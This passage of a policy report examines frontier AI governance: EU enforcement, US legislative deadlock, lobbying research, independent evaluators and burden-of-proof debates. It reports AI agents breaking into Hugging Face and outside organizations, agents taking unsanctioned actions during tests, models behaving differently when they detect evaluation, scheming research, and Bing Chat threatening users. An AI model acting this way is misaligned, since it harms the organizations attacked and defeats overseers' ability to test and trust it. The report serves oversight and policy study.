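Europe comes closest to controlling release, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can only "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* makes refusal punishable by a fine. A developer that expected to earn more than 3% of its turnover from the model might be tempted to pay the fine, though it would be defying a regulator that could presumably act again.

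### The first test of Europe's powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. They were general, though Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in Europe, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has since turned to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

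According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 6 it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

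Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. In its guidance, the Commission ties the duties to placing a model on the EU market, which may exclude purely experimental use inside a laboratory. But it also tells providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would seem to include testing. If the narrower reading prevails, the Commission will have strong powers over products but rather weak ones over laboratories, where both incidents began.

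### What legislators can know

According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post". Regulators can punish late reporting, but they depend on the company to notice an incident and tell them. In an open letter, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit and could probably check only a few of these claims.

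Congress may be further behind. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls it unprepared and proposes a commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts that would report within six months. She points to the commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. Unlike those commissions, which studied events that were largely over, an AI commission would be studying a technology that could change before it reported.

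Legislators reply that they can regulate AI without understanding neural networks, just as they can regulate aviation without knowing how to fly. They say they need the power to make experts answer questions and the money to hire some of them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the summer's attacks. An engineer whose warning was dismissed could now take it to a regulator. These measures answer much of the objection that lawmakers know too little about AI, provided the law compels disclosure and someone reads the disclosures and warnings.

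### Lobbying and the supply of evidence

Dependence on outside knowledge can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,410 people lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The sums in campaign politics are larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that favors regulation.

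These figures measure effort, not results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one route by which industry might capture a regulator: public comments on rules that US agencies are considering. It tests the theory of information capture, which holds that well-resourced companies win by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

The researchers collected 40 federal requests for comment on AI from 10 agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. After they removed very short submissions, mass-campaign duplicates and supplementary material, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. The extraction was fairly accurate when checked against comments they had labeled by hand. They then compared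 types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for some organizations having commented many times.

Businesses cited less than other organizations. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

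The study also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and that share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

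Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control through information. That limited conclusion seems right, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer has no published source to cite for things it alone knows, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing. A company could therefore have a large advantage in knowledge and still submit a comment with few references. Tran and colleagues also could not determine whether any citation changed a regulator's mind, because many of the proposals never became rules.

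Earlier research on industry's influence through public comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but also a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. They add that industry has a much greater advantage through other routes, including the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress.

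It can also be hard to tell regulatory capture from cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law. Because the law exempts companies earning less than $500 million, it is hard to explain their support as an attempt to burden small rivals with costs they cannot afford. They may have judged the requirement inexpensive or useful. In a piece for the Brookings Institution, which discloses that Google is a donor, Beier and MacCarthy cite the two companies' support as evidence that a coalition for regulation exists.

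### Deadlock in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety duties for frontier developers. It has spent much of its effort debating whether states may have such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's statutes remained law.

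The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft of June 2026, would set federal duties for large developers and, in exchange, override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a floor under state regulation into a federal ceiling.

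His group repeated the point in September. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), 20 organizations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let states add to any federal law. They also asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. Beier and MacCarthy prefer a middle course in which federal law would displace state law only on biological weapons and cybersecurity.

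The Senate talks have fared no better. In early September a bipartisan Senate bill was still the most likely route to action in 2026, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), but senators disagreed about how far it should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said a committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that." The White House accord with the companies also appeared on September 29.

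Democrats then won both chambers in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centers, according to voter surveys mentioned in Uuk's newsletter. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Its majority will probably be friendlier to regulation, but President Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law before 2029 needs either his signature or many Republican votes, and getting either may require the law to override some state laws.

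Deadlock in Congress weakens the claim that only lawmakers can bind every company. They can do so in principle, but in the United States they have done so only state by state. Because states have acted, the deadlock does not entirely defeat the case for lawmakers.

### Courts and a new agency

A federal law on frontier AI would probably need an agency to run it. The government's AI testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, as Baird points out, develops consensus standards and does not regulate. Two lines of Supreme Court decisions limit the kind of agency Congress could create instead.

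In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress gave an AI agency a vague instruction to prevent "catastrophic risk", a court could reject the agency's view of whether a new danger counted. Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly, but it would have to anticipate which powers the agency will need, which is difficult when the technology changes this fast. The ruling also restrains officials who stretch old laws. If a court hears a challenge to the Commerce Department's June shutdown of Anthropic's models, it need not accept the department's reading of export control law.

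The Supreme Court has also limited Congress's power to protect agency leaders from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the bureau's single director at will. In September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it let President Trump keep a member of the Federal Trade Commission out of office while her case proceeded, although the statute allows dismissal only for cause. An AI commission that Congress designed to be independent of the White House would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

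Some people would welcome a president's power to dismiss an AI agency's leaders, because a president, unlike a commissioner, answers to voters. But the agency's caution would then depend on the president's. Trump has threatened to use regulatory power against frontier AI companies if they slowed down, and he might carry out such a threat through an agency whose leaders he could dismiss.

One of the better arguments for control by law is that developers can challenge decisions. Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity in June, when two models went offline because of a letter that gave no specifics. Beier and MacCarthy conclude that Congress should hold export control decisions to the same standards as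 the rest of AI law. Otherwise, they argue, an administration could ignore the new statute.

### Companies beyond the border

No legislature governs the whole industry, but one with a large market can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there. The AI Act applies to any company that makes a model available in the EU, wherever it is based, and foreign providers must appoint a representative there. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU, but it loses the revenue. Even then, a model that it trains and uses at home might attack a computer in Europe, as the Hugging Face case suggests.

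Open-weight models are harder for lawmakers to control. The EU AI Act exempts some freely licensed models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The European Commission can fine the developer of such a model if the developer has assets or customers in Europe, but it cannot recall copies already on other people's machines.

A treaty would close more of the gap, and the EU is pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that EU leaders hope a weakened Trump will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time.

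## Independent evaluators: what they can see and what they can stop

Regulators in Europe and California get much of their information about frontier models from the companies that build them. Independent evaluators have no model of their own to sell and can check what those companies report. Critics answer that evaluators are too few, see only what developers choose to show them, and cannot stop anything.

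### Who tests frontier models

Britain's AISI has an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was about to get a new director in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two bodies as voluntary. Neither body can make a developer hand over a model, although the EU's AI Office can.

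Several private organizations evaluate AI models. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates behavior such as deception and manipulation. Another, Irregular, measures how well models can hack.

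METR had considerable access even before the promises of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ.

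### From agreement to report

No common standard governs evaluations before release, but most go through the same steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator sign an agreement. Developers usually write a separate contract for each evaluator, and the public rarely sees the terms, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*.
2. They choose a subject. OpenAI describes its approach as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5 the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.
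3. The developer gives access to the model, often to a checkpoint, a version saved during training. It may switch off the safeguards so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
4. The evaluator tests the model in the time allowed. Some evaluators get less than a week before release, some get more than 20 working days, and some get no access until the model is public. More time lets them design their own tests and rerun those that go wrong.
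5. The evaluator drafts a report, and the developer usually reads it before anyone else. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such contract in unusual detail. From early December 2026, Transluce staff have six weeks at OpenAI to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approved the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee.

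Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about unreleased models. The second restriction is more serious. The Hugging Face attack arose long before the final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), so the public would not see Transluce's results on the kind of model most relevant to that attack. However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings and can veto safety-related decisions.

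### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes; the best current practice |
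| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Broad enough to test most of what the company says | The same, with fewer assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to expose deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

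This access can include the inside of the model, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for its most advanced developers. They want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, and because a good test result shows little about how well a company protects its models from theft. They also want audit findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days or weeks.

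Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the paper acknowledges that auditors can promise little so far. Below AAL-4, they cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important, such as a second training run.

### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

This limit matters for the plan that Dario Amodei published on September 12, 2026. He urged companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

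Anthropic began to act on its commitment a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis. The company can still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrass it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

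OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the three besides Transluce:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It is asking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the safeguards would notice.
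- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees.

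Even Apollo Research, which can talk to OpenAI's employees, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer outside the approved group therefore could not tell Apollo in confidence that a warning had been dismissed. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

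OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, judging by the published terms. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, though it is too early, after two months, to know whether the access is permanent. The promise is also voluntary, like the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic weakened in February.

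### The UK institute's hardest test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the most secure simulated company network it had built. Because the result was so clear, the test is a good case for tracing what happens after an evaluator reports a finding.

The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulation where people or models can practice attacks without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI's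 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

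The conditions favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a customer could get the public version to break into a real company's network. The jump in ability is harder to dismiss. Irregular also found a jump, using real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so Irregular's result is less dramatic than AISI's.

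AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the public learned of AISI's result about two weeks after the launch. By then, OpenAI had given the model its own highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI said its results supported that rating.

The finding obliged nobody to act. No British law attaches a duty to such a result. In California, the "Critical" rating can have legal force because OpenAI must follow its own safety framework, but OpenAI assigned the rating itself. The European Commission could ask questions or run its own evaluation in response. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations that could be attacked to reassess their defenses.

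OpenAI's own safeguards limit customers' access to this ability, and the published evidence that they work also comes from OpenAI. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

### Expertise without a product to sell

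A company's engineers know more about their own training runs than any outsider can, but recognizing a scheming model takes different skills from building a useful one. Apollo Research argues that an evaluator who works with several developers can build those skills better than any of them would alone. An evaluator can also examine trade secrets and publish only a conclusion, which gives the public more information than a company could safely disclose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts much of this but says outside assessments should complement internal safety work, not replace it.

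Independent evaluators are unelected, and most don't answer to voters or a legislature. Estlund's objection to rule by experts would therefore apply if they claimed the authority to stop AI projects, but not while they only advise.

Few governments have given evaluators such authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Almost every evaluation body it found lacked the power to act on its own findings, and only the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. The sample leaves out the United States and China, so it describes governments that would find it hard to control a developer anyway.

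Evaluators have influence through publicity. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents informed the public about the Hugging Face attack, and its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. But publicity works slowly and depends on who is paying attention. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

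### Access, independence and numbers

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Transluce's partial remedy is to publish which of its requests OpenAI refuses and how each refusal affected Transluce's conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the result.

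More access can also make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also fears that auditors with a desk and a badge will make friends with the staff and hesitate to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The two demands conflict, since an auditor who interviews people every day cannot easily remain a stranger. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but such rules address financial and career interests better than friendships.

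The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest limit to fix quickly. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A team of six falls far short of that at a large developer. METR is also working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the evidence about two leading companies. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow rapidly without losing quality, but auditors will need time to gain experience even if demand for them rises.

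### Tests that age and models that notice them

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once every new model solves a range, evaluators can no longer use it to determine which model is more dangerous.

Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered supposed AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

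Some test findings are less reliable than others because a model may notice that it is being tested. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, whatever it thought was going on. Good behavior is harder to interpret, since the model may be safe or may have noticed the test. Evaluators can therefore show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. Apollo Research (2026) wants deeper access to models for this reason, and IAPS wants developers to keep the chain of thought readable.

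Developers may also train for the test, and keeping the questions secret helps limit this. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of secrecy in a market of six developers and 51 groups of customers. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to check, because the simulation depends on their many simplifying choices.

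Another remedy is to test more often. AISI suggests repeating tests when a model in training passes the previous best, when a developer gives it new tools, and when outside research makes new abilities accessible. Chiodo would also sample a model's ordinary work when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that no one can anticipate new problems from samples of past behavior.

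Testing has risks of its own. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 AISI disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An evaluator that tests a dangerous ability needs to contain the model as carefully as the model's developer should.

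## Who must supply the evidence, and how much is enough

Test results are often missing or ambiguous when someone has to decide about a model. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side must produce evidence, and what happens if that side does not. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a new model would help an amateur make a pathogen. On the same evidence, the company may release the model if the burden lies with those who want to restrict it, but not if the burden lies with the company.

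### Two demands under one name

Some people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy want evidence of harm before lawmakers write a rule. Others make the opposite demand and want evidence of safety before a company releases a model, which is roughly what drug regulators require.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of the first demand from the fight over California's SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom said in his veto message that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The Federation of American Scientists also appeals to evidence but makes nearly the reverse demand, asking for verifiable evidence before anyone relies on AI when the stakes are high.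 Tran and colleagues mention a 2021 memorandum in which the Biden administration committed federal agencies to "evidence-based decisions", a phrase that fits either demand.

American policymakers have mostly put the burden of proof on those who want rules. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state policy committees, finds that the committees tended to treat AI as unavoidable and hardly considered slowing or refusing it. The study contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which those who promote a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread.

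Both demands are impossible to meet if taken far enough. Nobody can produce evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened, and no finite set of tests can show that a model is completely harmless. A workable rule has to define what counts as evidence and how much is enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, accepts prediction and modeling as evidence, as well as observed harm. By that standard, the absence of past disasters would not have been reason enough to reject SB 1047.

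### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that estimates of catastrophic AI risk cannot be calibrated against past events. Insurers can price car insurance because they have data on millions of crashes. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that no such data exist for artificial general intelligence, and that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. A law based on a bad estimate could impose large costs without preventing any harm.

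Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argues more narrowly that lawmakers should leave existing law alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot tells an amateur only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot does little good. Casado's firm funds a campaign group that opposes AI regulation, but it is still sensible to ask how much risk AI adds.

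Both arguments date from 2024. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so unauthorized hacking by AI is no longer hypothetical. The objection has weakened less for larger and rarer dangers, where there may be no smaller incident to learn from.

### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, but they object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments cannot act. They argue that the evidence available at any moment is skewed, partly because developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew.

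They also describe a legal incentive not to document dangers. Lawyers advise companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can sway a jury, and companies have lost cases because of such documents. Requiring developers to document dangers will produce evidence, but without that requirement a developer may be better off never writing them down. A regulator who waits for proof could therefore wait a long time, even if the danger is real and some employees suspect it.

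Casper and colleagues draw their historical argument from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements, unlabeled, beside a passage from Lofgren's letter and invite readers to guess which is about AI. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

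These precedents show that an industry can abuse the call for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doubt of 1965 was partly manufactured. Much of the doubt about catastrophic AI risk, however, comes from researchers with nothing to sell. The choice of cases also favors the conclusion, because tobacco and fossil fuels both turned out to be dangerous. A fair test would also include technologies whose feared harms never arrived. The argument about legal incentives is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

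Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information.

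They list 15 goals of the second kind, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since moved closer to the goals by requiring incident reports and published safety frameworks.

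Casper and colleagues call the burden of mistakenly requiring a company to register a model "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less so for third-party assessments, since evaluators are scarce and good tests take weeks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) warns that regulators have no settled method for deciding when an evaluation is worth the burden it puts on a developer. Without one, they may demand too little evidence or too much.

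### Where the two camps meet

A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues found its recommendations vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies.

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, published a fuller statement in *Science*. They disclosed company ties, gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of evidence-based policy gone wrong, and urged governments to speed up the production of evidence. They would require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and track harm after release.

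The two groups largely agree on process rules but differ on testing before release. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to encourage it, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. The *Science* article also puts more emphasis on marginal risk. It suggests that if AI makes a biological attack easier to plan, governments might do well to tighten controls on the companies that sell the biological materials. Neither paper says how strong the evidence must be before a government may stop a release.

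### If-then commitments

The *Science* article recommends specifying in advance what evidence would trigger which policy, so that people can agree on a response before they agree on the risk. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that a similar idea in the earlier article closely resembled if-then commitments, which some AI companies had already adopted.

Safety frameworks contain what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a dangerous capability, its developer must hold it back until its protections are ready. Someone who expects the capability soon can support the commitment for the protection it will soon bring, and someone who expects the capability never to arrive can support it because it will then require little more than testing.

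Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then promise about chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, the capability that triggers the promise, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Once a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

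Ideally, researchers would test the tripwire by giving novices the model, asking them to make a weapon, and comparing them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so researchers can instead give people laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn which steps need the most help. The easiest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a real project, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not have reached it. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by adding protections when a model gets close.

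An if-then commitment is a middle course because it shifts the burden of proof. The developer may proceed without showing that a model is safe until the model approaches the tripwire, and must then show that its protections work.

Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, admits that tests can never fully rule out a dangerous capability and that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. He also expected voluntary promises to fail eventually under commercial pressure and wanted regulation to replace them.

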